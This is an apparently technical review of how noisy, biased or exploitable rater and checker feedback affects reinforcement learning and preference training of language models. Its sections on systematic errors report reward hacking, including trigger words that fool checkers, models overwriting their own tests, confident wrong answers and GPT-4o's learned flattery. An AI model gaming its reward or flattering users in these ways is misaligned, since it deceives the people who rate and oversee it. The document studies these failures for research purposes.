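In 2013, Natarajan and colleagues showed how to train a classifier on labels that flip at random with known probabilities. They replaced the loss with a corrected one whose average over the flips equals the loss on the true label. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, apply the same idea to verdicts from automated checkers. Their backward correction replaces each verdict, 1 for approval and 0 for rejection, with

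(verdict − FPR)/J

With TPR at 0.8 and FPR at 0.3, an approval counts as 1.4 and a rejection as −0.6. A good output then earns 0.8 × 1.4 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 1 on average, and a bad one earns 0.3 × 1.4 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0, as they would with an error-free rater. However, individual rewards vary more, because the correction divides them by J. If J is 0.1, the gap between the rewards for an approval and a rejection is ten times as large as it would be without the correction.

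Their forward correction needs only the TPR. It multiplies ∇ log π by 1 − TPR after an approval and by −TPR after a rejection. In the example, these weights are 0.2 and −0.8, which average to 0 for a good output and −J for a bad one. On average, the learner therefore moves away from bad outputs and neither toward nor away from good ones.

These corrections don't change the direction of the average policy gradient. That direction is already right without them, because by the identity above, the average gradient from uncorrected verdicts is J times the gradient from error-free ones. The forward correction subtracts the TPR from every verdict, and subtracting a constant leaves the average gradient unchanged. The backward correction also subtracts a constant and divides by J, which changes only the size of the step. GRPO removes even these differences when it subtracts the group's average and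 divides by its standard deviation. Cai and colleagues point this out and skip GRPO's standardisation when they use their corrections.

They tested the forward correction with a program that checks final answers to maths problems against a key and sometimes rejects right answers in an unexpected format. Averaged over six benchmarks, four models trained with the correction scored 1.4 to 2.4 percentage points higher than the same models trained on the program's uncorrected verdicts. In another test, the checker approved 20% of wrong answers, and it rejected 5% of right answers in some formats and 45% in others. Training on these verdicts lowered a small model's average score from 20.3% to 17.6%, while the two corrections raised it to 31.2% and 31.9%.

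Such a large difference is hard to attribute to the corrections, because J was positive for every format and the corrections only change the baseline and the scale. The corrected runs also dropped the standardisation, which may account for some or all of the gain.

### Flipped comparisons

A rater who compares two outputs can record the wrong choice by mistake. If she would prefer output a with probability P, and each choice flips with probability ε, the data show a winning with probability

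ε + (1 − 2ε)P

This has the same form as the identity for verdicts, with 1 − 2ε in place of J. If ε is below one half, raters still choose the right output more than half the time.

With the flips, the win rates no longer fit the Bradley–Terry model. In the previous section, a beat b 75% of the time, b beat c 75% of the time, and a should have beaten c 90% of the time. With ε = 0.1, these rates become 70%, 70% and 82%, but the model would predict 84% for the third from the first two. The flips also prevent any output from winning more than 1 − ε of its comparisons, however good it is.

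Robust direct preference optimisation, which Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan introduced in 2024, applies loss correction to DPO. If ℓ(a) is the usual DPO loss when the data record a as the winner, and ℓ(b) is the loss when they record b, the corrected loss for a is

((1 − ε)ℓ(a) − εℓ(b))/(1 − 2ε)

Suppose P = 0.9 and ε = 0.3, so that a wins 66% of the recorded comparisons. Ordinary DPO fits a preference of 66%, while the corrected loss recovers 90%. An earlier variant called conservative DPO replaces each recorded choice with a mixture of 1 − ε for the winner and ε for the loser. Here it fits a preference of only 56%, because it makes the policy more cautious instead of undoing the flips.

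The correction makes each training step noisier. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares the weights these methods give each step. If the policy predicts the recorded choice with probability m, ordinary DPO weights the step by 1 − m. Robust DPO adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to that weight. At ε = 0.3 the added term is 0.75, so the weight never falls below 0.75, and the steps cancel only when enough other comparisons push the policy in the opposite direction.

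A flip rate of ε multiplies the bound on robust DPO's error by 1/(1 − 2ε), which is 2.5 at ε = 0.3. Since the bound falls like 1/√n with n comparisons, matching the bound for flip-free data then takes 6.25 times as many comparisons.

The data requirement is similar without the correction. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) analyse DPO and related losses after a limited number of training steps, before the loss has fallen far. They assume that the examples form two clusters in the model's feature space, one for each preference. If the clusters are tight and far apart, and there are enough examples, the model's error on new comparisons stays close to zero until ε is just below one half. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of examples needed grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2ε)². Im and Li cite concerns that more than 25% of the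 labels in HH-RLHF, a preference dataset, are noisy. If 25% of the labels were flipped at random, this factor would be 4.

The experiments used sets of statements that test a language model for particular attitudes. When the model's features separated the two sides well, accuracy fell only at high flip rates. It began falling at lower rates when the two sides were closer together. An instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 separated them best and was the most robust, while a smaller Llama model separated them least and was the least robust. Training on the same data can therefore tolerate more flips with one model than with another.

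### Estimating the error rates

Developers rarely know the error rates, but they can have experts check a sample. If the rater approved 80 of 100 outputs that the experts call good and 30 of 100 that they call bad, the estimate of J is 0.5, with a standard error of about 0.06. This assumes that the experts are right.

Cai and colleagues estimate the false negative rate, 1 − TPR, during training by using a small language model to recheck a random sample of the rejected answers. If the checker approves 400 answers and rejects 600, and the language model accepts 10 of 60 sampled rejections, that suggests 100 of the 600 were wrongly rejected. The estimated rate is then 100/(400 + 100), or 20%. The method assumes that the checker's approvals are correct, which is reasonable for a strict answer-matching program but often not for a person.

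The experiments also tested both corrections with wrong estimates of the error rates. The actual false positive rate was 0.1 and the actual false negative rate was 0.2. The backward correction worked well when the assumed rates were too low, but it got worse when they were too high, because it then divided by too small a number. The forward correction's results hardly changed.

For comparisons, assuming the wrong flip rate changes the preference that the model learns. If option a wins a share w of the recorded comparisons and developers assume a flip rate of e, the corrected loss fits a preference for a of (w − e)/(1 − 2e). In the example where a wins 66% and the true flip rate is 0.3, assuming 0.2 gives 77% instead of 90%. Assuming 0.35 gives 103%, which is impossible, so the estimated difference in reward grows without limit.

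The flip rate may also differ between pairs. Suppose raters would prefer a to b 90% of the time and c to b 70% of the time, so a is the best. If long answers make the first comparison difficult and 40% of its choices flip, a beats b in only 58% of the recorded choices. If the second comparison has no flips, a reward model fitted to this data ranks c above a, even though most of the recorded choices for each pair favor the better answer.

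Xu and colleagues try to correct for this by predicting a separate flip probability for each pair. They predict it from the lengths of the two outputs, how predictable the outputs are to the language model, and how far apart their estimated rewards are. The method alternates between updating these predictions and updating the policy. A pair has no effect on training when its predicted flip probability is one half, and when the probability is higher, the method treats the output the rater rejected as the winner. Xu and colleagues argue that, with accurate flip probabilities, the policy learns what it would have learned from clean data.

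Accurate flip probabilities are hard to get. If a wins 70% of the time, raters may prefer it 70% of the time with no flips, or 90% of the time with a quarter of the choices flipped. More comparisons of the same pair can't distinguish these cases, so the method has to assume how flips depend on things like length. It also uses the policy's own rewards to predict flips, so it may treat a real preference that the policy hasn't learned yet as an error.

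### How random errors slow GRPO

In reinforcement learning, J determines the direction of the average update but not its speed. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives both for GRPO. For a single task where the probability of a bad output is p = 1 − g, the approval rate is q = TPR − Jp, and the standard deviation of the verdicts is s(p) = √(q(1 − q)).

After GRPO standardises the verdicts in a large group, they average Jp/s(p) for a good output and −J(1 − p)/s(p) for a bad one. Let p = σ(z), where z is the number that training adjusts. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to z is 1 − p for a bad output and −p for a good one. Averaging over both kinds of output, with learning rate η, gives

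dz/dt = η[p(1 − p)(−J(1 − p)/s(p)) + (1 − p)(−p)(Jp/s(p))] = −ηJp(1 − p)/s(p)

where t counts updates. A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, so

dp/dt = −ηJp²(1 − p)²/s(p)

The share of bad outputs, p, falls towards zero if J is positive and rises towards one if J is negative. If J = 0, p doesn't change on average, although random variation in each sampled group still moves it. With a KL penalty, p settles between zero and one, below its starting value if J is positive and above it if J is negative.

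The equation assumes small steps and large groups. When there are several good outputs and several bad ones, the sign of J still determines whether the total share of bad outputs falls. If that share falls, the good output that was most likely at the start eventually replaces the other good ones.

GRPO can't create outputs that have zero probability. At p = 1 the right-hand side is zero, so a policy that never produces a good output continues to produce none. Rater errors don't change this. With an FPR of 0.1, the rater has a 57% chance of approving at least one of eight bad attempts, and GRPO then reinforces the ones she approved. These updates favour no particular bad output on average, but they still change the policy.

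Near p = 0, the speed depends on which errors the rater makes. If she sometimes rejects good outputs, her verdicts keep varying even when almost every output is good, so s(p) approaches a positive constant and the share of bad outputs falls like 1/t. If she never rejects a good output, s(p) shrinks along with p. GRPO divides by s(p), so the rare bad outputs get larger updates and their share falls like 1/t².

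The table shows how long p takes to fall from 50% to two lower levels, in units of 1/η updates. These figures come from the equation because the paper's separate formula for the relative speed of noisy training appears to have J inverted.

| Rater | J | Time to reach 1% bad | Time to reach 0.1% bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 1 | 20 | 63 |
| TPR 1, FPR 0.5 | 0.5 | 29 | 90 |
| TPR 0.8, FPR 0.3 | 0.5 | 90 | 815 |
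| TPR 0.5, FPR 0 | 0.5 | 108 | 1,012 |

Halving J can therefore much more than double the training time. Compared with an error-free rater, a rater with TPR 0.8 and FPR 0.3 (J = 0.5) makes training about half as fast at p = 50%, but makes reaching p = 0.1% take 13 times as long. In theory the policy reaches the same end point, but a fixed training budget may run out long before then.

### The experiment with artificial errors

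Rad and colleagues tested the equation on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model. They trained it with GRPO on 10,239 Python programming problems, randomly flipping the unit test results. They used groups of eight attempts and no KL penalty, and ran each setting five times for 1,410 steps. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of the 594 validation problems on the first attempt.

| J | FPR | False negative rate | Problems solved after training |
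|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

The model improved when J was positive, barely changed at zero, and collapsed when J was negative, as the equation predicts. But the accuracies were still far apart when training stopped, so the experiment doesn't show that the noisy runs would have caught up.

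The difference between the two runs with J = 0.3 goes against the late-stage rates, though Rad and colleagues interpret it as support for them. Under the theory, the run without false negatives should be faster in the end, but it did worse. The full equation does explain the result. With J fixed, a rater whose only errors are rejecting good outputs gives faster progress while most outputs are bad, and one whose only errors are approving bad outputs gives faster progress once most are good. At 12.8% accuracy, the run without false positives should be about 2.3 times as fast as the other.

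The equation doesn't explain the speed of the collapse. At the starting accuracy, the run with J = −0.1 should have moved about an eighth as fast as the better run with J = 0.3, yet it lost almost all its accuracy. Rad and colleagues suggest that the model may have started writing programs that exceeded the length limit. The training software gave such programs a reward of zero whether or not they would have been correct, which may have lowered J further.

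### Random flips and wrong answer keys

Rad and colleagues conclude that errors mainly slow training down as long as J is positive. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, find that errors lowered the accuracy a model reached, and that better algorithms didn't recover the lost accuracy. The two studies used different kinds of error.

In the first study, a correct program that failed its tests by chance could pass on the next attempt. Zhu and Kang instead trained on maths questions with wrong answer keys, so the checker rejected the right answer every time. Suppose the right answer is 12 and the key has 15. If the model answers 12 in 60% of its attempts, 15 in 15% and something else in 25%, the checker approves none of the good outputs and 37.5% of the bad ones. J is therefore −0.375, and GRPO will train the model to answer 15.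 If half the keys are wrong, J is 1 on half the questions and zero or negative on the rest, a difference that averaging hides. The equation still applies to each question, but it doesn't predict that more training will fix the errors.

Earlier studies suggested that wrong answer keys do little harm, but in at least one of them the keys were partly right. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues reported that a model trained only on supposedly wrong answers came within 5% of one trained on correct answers on MATH-500, a standard set of maths problems. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of the supposedly wrong answers and found that 8 were right. Some problems had several valid answers but the original key listed only one, and in other cases the checker had failed to recognise the same answer in a different format.

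GPT-5 Pro listed every valid answer to each problem. A symbolic checker and then GPT-5 looked for any "wrong" answer that matched one, and people checked the results. The GPT-5 judge made no mistakes in the last sample of 100, which puts its error rate below about 3% with 95% confidence. The process removed 16.4% of the data, a much smaller share than in the first sample, and left 12,769 problems with wrong keys.

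Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on these problems was 9.0% less accurate on MATH-500 than the same model trained on correct keys, and 8.5% to 10.0% less accurate on competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. The drop in accuracy grew steadily from about 1.5% when a tenth of the keys were wrong to 9.8% when all of them were. More training is unlikely to close these gaps, because accuracy had stopped improving after three passes through the data.

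The wrong keys were mistakes the model had made earlier, so it could match them easily. It earned 149% more reward during training than with correct keys. Random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 were even more harmful as keys, and left the model 6.7% to 27.8% less accurate than before training. GRPO may have contributed to this, because a single chance match in a group of 16 gets an advantage of nearly 4.

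The evidence for tolerance is stronger when verdicts flip independently. Zhu and Kang cite a 2025 study by Lv and colleagues in which a model still improved substantially with up to 40% of its rewards flipped. At that rate J is 0.2, so the equation also predicts improvement. Zhu and Kang object that checkers in practice usually follow fixed rules and don't flip verdicts at random. This limits where the result applies but doesn't refute it. A person who misreads a log may judge it correctly the next time, so her errors can be closer to random flips than a program's.

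They also tried five improved algorithms with half the keys wrong, including Cai and colleagues' forward correction with the true error rates. None was more than 2% better than plain GRPO on all the benchmarks, and all were 3.1% to 7.3% worse than GRPO with correct keys.

Finally, they tested real human errors. BIRD is a dataset of questions about databases, each with a reference query that should find the answer. Zhu and Kang checked 600 of its examples by hand and corrected 372 of them. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters were 5.7% to 12.1% more accurate after training on the corrected examples than on the originals. Applying the forward correction to the originals gave no consistent improvement. It assumes the checker is equally likely to reject a right answer on every question, but a wrong reference query leads the checker to reject right answers to that question repeatedly.

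## Systematic rater errors

A wrong answer key makes a checker reject the same right answer every time. Errors can also depend on how an output looks, in which case the policy can learn to produce outputs that mislead the rater. Suppose a rater approves 70% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, except that she approves 90% of wrong answers that sound confident. If 5% of the wrong answers sound confident at the start, her FPR is 0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 90% = 14%, and J is 0.70 − 0.14 = 0.56. If her errors were random, training with this J would steadily improve the policy. But the policy that gets the most approval here is always wrong and always confident, and she approves 90% of its answers, compared with 70% for a policy that is always right.

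This depends on the policy as well as the rater, so J can't predict it. The table uses the closed form for the best policy under a KL penalty and assumes half of the starting answers are correct. A smaller β lets the policy move further from its starting point.

| KL penalty β | Correct answers | Approval | J on this policy's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 42% | 0.56 |
| 1 | 63% | 51% | 0.52 |
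| 0.2 | 85% | 70% | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 73% | 75% | −0.19 |
| 0.05 | 27% | 85% | −0.20 |

Approval rises steadily down the table, but accuracy peaks at about where J reaches zero. Lowering β makes an output more common if its approval rate is above the policy's current average. Correct answers meet this condition as long as the FPR is below 70%, which is when J is positive. J therefore shows whether a little more optimisation will improve accuracy, but not what the final accuracy will be.

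The policy that training converges to depends on whether the rater approves some kind of bad output more often than good outputs. If the rater approved only 60% of confident wrong answers, a policy that was always right would get the most approval, though confident errors would still slow learning.

### Planted errors in arithmetic

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted systematic errors in a program that checks arithmetic. The problems were sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, so the experimenters always knew the right answer. They trained two open language models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. At each step, the model made four attempts at each of 64 new problems.

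Some checkers made random errors. Others rejected right answers in a certain format, approved wrong answers that were close enough to the right one, or approved anything that contained a chosen word. The table shows what share of 500 new problems the models then solved on a single attempt.

| What the checker did | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Made no errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
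| Approved half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejected half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejected right answers that used a common LaTeX bracket | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejected right answers that did not use it | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Approved wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Approved anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Approved anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

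Systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning. The models first stopped using the format that the checker rejected, then learned from accurate verdicts. This happened even when the checker rejected every correct answer in English, so its false negative rate started close to 1. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive English words that confused the language detector.

"Delay" may understate the harm in some OLMo runs. In two rows of the table, false negatives left OLMo about 9 and 13.5 percentage points below the error-free run, and 500 steps is too few to tell whether it would have caught up. False negatives also can't merely delay learning unless the checker accepts some alternative answer. If it rejects every answer in some subject, the model gets no useful signal there.

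Systematic false positives did more damage. When the checker accepted approximate answers, the false positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50. By then the checker approved almost every attempt, so attempts at the same problem rarely differed in reward. The model had little to learn from, and its accuracy plateaued. The word "Certainly" also led to a plateau, but "python" made accuracy fall to almost zero.

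The equation for random errors predicts a collapse only if J is negative. J can't be negative for a checker that approves every right answer and anything containing "python", because its TPR is 1. Here a right answer always received the same reward as a wrong one with the trigger word, but using the word was easier to learn.

The three outcomes were similar with two other training algorithms, with three random seeds, and with a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo.

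### Why one trigger is worse than another

The models did more than add the trigger word to their usual answers. They put "Certainly" before mostly correct reasoning, but when the trigger was "python", they wrote Python-like code followed by made-up output containing an arbitrary number.

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage of a trigger. They compute each output's advantage by standardising its true correctness within its group, as GRPO does with rewards, then average the advantages over the outputs that contain the trigger. The result is positive if those outputs are correct more often than the others.

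Suppose all attempts form one group and 20% of them are correct. The standard deviation is 0.4, so a correct attempt has an advantage of 2 and a wrong one −0.5. If attempts that open with a certain phrase are correct 40% of the time, the phrase has a conditional advantage of 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. If attempts that contain code are correct 2% of the time, code has a conditional advantage of −0.45. If training makes every output resemble those that open with the phrase, accuracy moves towards 40%. If it makes them resemble those that contain code, accuracy moves towards 2%. Both results ignore anything else the model learns during training.

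To test the idea, they trained OLMo about 60 times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. The phrases appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's outputs. Four of them show the pattern:

| Trigger | Starting frequency | Conditional advantage | Share correct at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
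| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Frequent triggers with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. With the trigger "reason step by", the model repeated its instructions instead of answering. Rare triggers with a negative conditional advantage did little harm, because they disappeared as correct answers became more common. Triggers with a positive conditional advantage spread along with correct answers, and accuracy levelled off. Developers can estimate a trigger's frequency and conditional advantage before training, but only if they know which sampled outputs are truly correct. They often use a cheap checker because finding that out is expensive.

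Since these quantities depend on the policy, the same checker can be harmless for one model and badly damage another. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python", so that error had no effect on it. But when the checker accepted approximate answers, the Qwen model's accuracy collapsed at every tolerance except the strictest, while the other models only plateaued.

A checker with a lower initial error rate can also do more harm. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of approximate answers that the checker accepted, so that it covered only one side of the right answer. The checker approved fewer wrong answers at the start, but the models ended up less accurate, especially OLMo, probably because one-sided errors teach a model to overestimate or underestimate. Suppose a model's guesses scatter around its target with a standard deviation of 5% of the right answer. If the checker accepts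 anything within 10% on either side, the model gets the most approval by aiming at the right answer. If the checker accepts only guesses between the right answer and 10% above it, aiming at the right answer wins approval 48% of the time, while aiming 5% too high wins it 68% of the time.

Triggers that work only some of the time are less dangerous. When "python" got a wrong answer approved 80% of the time, training was much slower but accuracy no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the models didn't exploit the word at all. Under these checkers, a right answer gets a higher average reward than a wrong answer containing the trigger.

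Egashira and colleagues also replaced the faulty checker with an error-free one at regular intervals. When they used the error-free checker for one step in ten, most runs that would have plateaued were only delayed, but preventing collapse required using it for one step in two. In most cases the models kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty checker then approved every answer, so the models learned only from the error-free one.

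### Errors in real test suites

Egashira and colleagues chose their triggers, so their results don't show how often such errors occur naturally. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied false positives that already existed in MBPP, a set of short programming problems. MBPP has about three tests per problem, and some wrong programs pass them all. A related project, MBPP+, adds about a hundred tests per problem.

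Zhang preregistered the main analyses and trained a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, in two ways. One rewarded programs for passing the original tests, and the other rewarded them for passing the extra tests. Both used GRPO on the same 250 problems for 400 steps, with five random seeds.

The models trained on the original tests earned 8.37 percentage points more reward during training. On held-out problems, they were 0.20 points less accurate, and the 95% upper bound on this gap was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set in advance. However, training raised accuracy on held-out MBPP problems by only 2.3 to 2.9 points, so a loss of 0.75 points would be about a quarter to a third of the benefit.

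The errors were concentrated in a minority of problems. On training problems where the untrained model had already produced programs that passed the original tests and failed the extra ones, 45.9% of approved programs were false positives by this measure, compared with 2.1% on the other problems. Zhang examined all 2,821 of the main model's false positives and judged that 47.6% of the programs were actually wrong. In many of the other cases, the extra tests were faulty.

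The share of false positives didn't grow during training or in 800-step runs with two other models, though one of those two tests was too weak to rule out a moderate rise. In about 12% of the groups with an approved program, all the approved programs were false positives, so GRPO reinforced only wrong programs. Yet the models don't seem to have learned a general way to pass tests with wrong programs. The wrong outputs were mostly ones that the untrained models already produced, and for the largest persistent error, all 55 wrong programs were different. A wrong program that passes the tests for one problem usually gets no reward on the next, whereas "python" was approved on every sum.

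Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable if the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. They argue that exploitability matters more than the rater's error rate, and they describe several natural examples. In one study, a language model acting as judge tended to approve outputs that began like reasoning, and after training, 94% of the policy's outputs were just "Thought Process:". In another, accuracy collapsed in five of ten runs on maths problems, mostly because the policy learned to give empty answers, which the judge approved. Whether an error is exploited also depends on the policy. When eight models could overwrite the tests that judged them, only two learned to do so.

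It can be hard to tell in advance whether an error is exploitable. Gupta and Joshi classify Zhu and Kang's wrong answer keys as errors that the policy can't exploit, but the model in that study matched the keys well enough to earn more reward than it did with correct keys. There is also no equation for exploitable errors like the one for random errors. Gupta and Joshi call this the largest gap in the field.

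### Thumbs-up ratings and GPT-4o

The raters in these experiments were programs or language models. The GPT-4o update described in the first section involved ratings from people. It made the model flatter its users and endorse their mistakes. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later.

The update included a reward based on users' ratings, new uses of memory, and fresher data. OpenAI's published account says that each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI considered the ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

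User ratings that are right about most things can still make training encourage flattery. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.3 lower than a frank one on the main reward but 0.5 higher on users' ratings. If the ratings have weight w and the main reward has weight 1 − w, the flattering answer's net advantage is 0.5w − 0.3(1 − w) = 0.8w − 0.3. Training therefore discourages flattery when the ratings have a weight of 30%, but encourages it at 40%.

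Offline evaluations and the trial with users looked good before the release. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation that specifically tracked sycophancy, and it went ahead with the release.

This is good evidence that the failure can happen in a commercial product. How much the ratings contributed is less clear, because OpenAI made several changes at once and did not report comparing the update with a version trained without the ratings.

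### Learning when the bias is unknown

OpenAI could correct its training because people recognised the flattery. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) studied learners that don't know how the observed reward differs from the true one. They proved that if every true reward function and every pattern of errors is possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half the worst policy's.

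Suppose the rater gives output a an average score of 0.9 and output b an average score of 0.3. These scores could be accurate, or the true values could be 0.1 and 0.7, with the rater reversing every score. The learner receives the same scores in both cases. If it chooses a with probability p, its regret is 0.6(1 − p) in the first case and 0.6p in the second. At least one of these is always 0.3 or more, which is half of the largest possible regret.

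The general proof also pairs each case where the true reward is R with one where the true reward is 1 − R and the errors produce the same observations. A policy's values in the two cases add up to the same total for every policy, so changing the policy to gain value in one case loses an equal amount in the other.

This theorem allows errors in every situation, but even a few errors can cause high regret. Everitt and colleagues next assumed that at most two of n situations give a false reward, that many situations are truly good, and that the learner can reach any situation and stay there. They still constructed a set of cases where the worst-case regret per step approaches 1 − 1/n, which is 0.99 with a hundred situations. After exploring, the learner settles in the situation it considers best. With two errors, that situation can actually be the worst, and the one with the lowest observed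 reward the best. This happens both to a learner that maximises observed reward and to a Bayesian learner that uses the observations only as evidence about the true reward. A learner can still do well on average if errors rarely fall on the situation that looks best.

One solution is to let the learner observe a situation's value from other situations. If the learner knows that errors occur in at most q situations, it can learn the true reward by observing each situation's value either from a situation known to be safe or from more than 2q others, most of which must give the correct value. Its average regret then goes to zero. For example, if three machines each log whether a coding assistant's program works, and the assistant has tampered with at most one log, the majority result is correct.

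This works only if errors depend on where the observation comes from. Everitt and colleagues consider that assumption natural for faulty sensors, but suggest that human misjudgements need different assumptions. If confident answers mislead a rater wherever she sees them, more observations from her will contain the same error.

Everitt and colleagues also suggest making the learner optimise less hard. If 50 situations look good enough and at most two of them are false, a learner that chooses among them at random will pick a false one at most 4% of the time. A learner that always chooses the one that looks best could pick a false one every time.

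In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider whether a learner can work out a person's biases from her behaviour. They treat behaviour as the result of a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and contains all her biases. They assume the learner already knows what she would do in every situation, so further observation can't help.

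Even then, any reward function is consistent with what she does, because we can pair it with a planner that ignores the reward and always produces her actual behaviour. More natural explanations can also conflict. The rater in our first example may want correct answers and be misled by confidence, or she may value confidence for its own sake and judge exactly as she intends. Both explanations predict the same verdicts, but the assistant should stop giving confident wrong answers if the first is true and give more of them if the second is.

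Scientists often deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and the planner. Any such program also determines the person's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. But adding a few lines to that shortest program turns it into an explanation in which the person wants to do exactly what she does, and does it perfectly, so this explanation is always among the simplest.

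Preferring simpler explanations also can't distinguish a person's goals from their opposites. If we reverse both the reward and the way the planner uses it, the behaviour stays the same and the program describing them is hardly longer. A person who pursues her goals fairly well then looks like one who has the opposite goals and pursues them very badly.

A realistic explanation is probably longer than these, because it has to describe each bias in detail. For instance, Armstrong and Mindermann point out that irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They argue that the realistic explanation is longer but don't prove it, and their results also depend on measuring length in a reasonable programming language.

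They propose adding what they call normative assumptions, about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. These assumptions can't be inferred from behaviour alone, but people must already share some of them, since they often agree about one another's mistakes. The Bradley–Terry model is also a normative assumption, because it treats a rater's less frequent choices as noise around her real preferences. If she usually picks a confident wrong answer over a hesitant correct one, the model gives the wrong answer the higher reward, and more comparisons only make that estimate more precise.

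Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, claims a lower bound for learning from biased comparisons. Let h be the share of situations where the feedback is biased, ε the size of the bias, and S the value at stake there. After n comparisons, the worst-case loss is supposed to be at least

(S/4) · exp(−4nhε · artanh(2ε))

This bound shrinks exponentially as comparisons accumulate, so it can't show that any gap is permanent, despite the paper's subtitle, "Why the Gap Always Wins". With h = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the bound falls from 25% of S to about 0.4% after 1,000 comparisons.

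The proof also has a problem. It compares two cases, in which the rater favours the better output with probability ½ + ε and ½ − ε respectively. If, as in the paper's own example, the better output is a in the first case and b in the second, she chooses a with probability ½ + ε in both. No number of comparisons can then tell the cases apart, so the paper's method for doing so fails. Everitt and colleagues' theorem applies again, with a permanent loss of up to half of what is at stake. The formula requires her choices to differ between the cases. But if they do, she favours the better output more often than not in both, so her feedback is weak but not misleading, and the problem is one of random errors.

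### Does tolerance of label noise help?

Neural networks can learn well from very noisy labels. In one well-known experiment, they learned to recognise handwritten digits even with twenty noisy labels for every correct one. Some people infer that biased human feedback will also do only limited damage. If the noisy labels in the experiment are spread evenly over the ten digits, every 21 labels include on average three for the right digit and two for each wrong one. The right digit is still the most common label, so a network that learns the most common label will be accurate.

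Critics of this inference reply that human errors are systematic. If people label most open-topped fours as nines, a network will reproduce that error more faithfully the better it fits the data. The digit experiment therefore supports the claim that training tolerates label errors only for scattered errors. A policy in training also generates the outputs that people rate, so it can make misleading ones more common, as in the example of confident answers.

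Defenders respond that language models get most of their abilities from predicting text, and that human feedback adjusts them only slightly. A KL penalty also keeps the policy close to its starting point. A model might have learned that threats or bribes can influence raters, but using them would require a large change from its starting behaviour.

The mathematics partly supports this. A policy that always produces one kind of output has a KL divergence of at least ln(1/p) from the starting policy, where p is the starting probability of that kind. For an output with a starting probability of one in a billion, this is about 20.7. In our first example, 2.5% of all starting answers are both wrong and confident, so always giving such answers requires a divergence of only 3.7, compared with 0.7 for always giving correct answers. Confident errors receive 0.2 more approval, so they become more common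 than correct answers when the penalty weight β is below about 0.2/3, or 0.067. The penalty therefore protects much better against bizarre exploits than against faults that are already common in ordinary text, such as flattery and overconfidence. Training to predict human text may make these faults easier to exploit, because that text contains many examples of what persuades people.

Defenders also point out that developers can find and fix such failures in current systems, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o within days. That worked because people recognised the flattery once they saw enough of it. If an error keeps misleading people after release, the ratings they give will keep rising and few will complain.

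## Raters who disagree with one another

Two careful raters can prefer different answers because they want different things. Suppose half of all raters always prefer a detailed explanation of Schrödinger's cat and half always prefer a brief one. If developers pool the choices, each answer wins half of its comparisons, and a Bradley–Terry model gives both the same reward. The rewards would also be equal if every rater had tossed a coin, so developers can't use a single reward function to tell disagreement from noise.

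### How often raters agree

Three early papers on training with human feedback report how often people make the same choice: *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), and the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022).

| Paper | Who judged the same outputs | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
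| *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* | Authors with each other, choosing the best of four outputs (chance is 25%) | about 60% |
| | Authors with hired raters, same task | 38% on sentiment, 46% on summaries |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Hired raters with each other, choosing between two summaries | 72% |
| | Researchers with each other, leaving out ties | 73% |
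| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Raters who produced the training data | 72.6% |
| | Other raters, hired separately | 77.3% |

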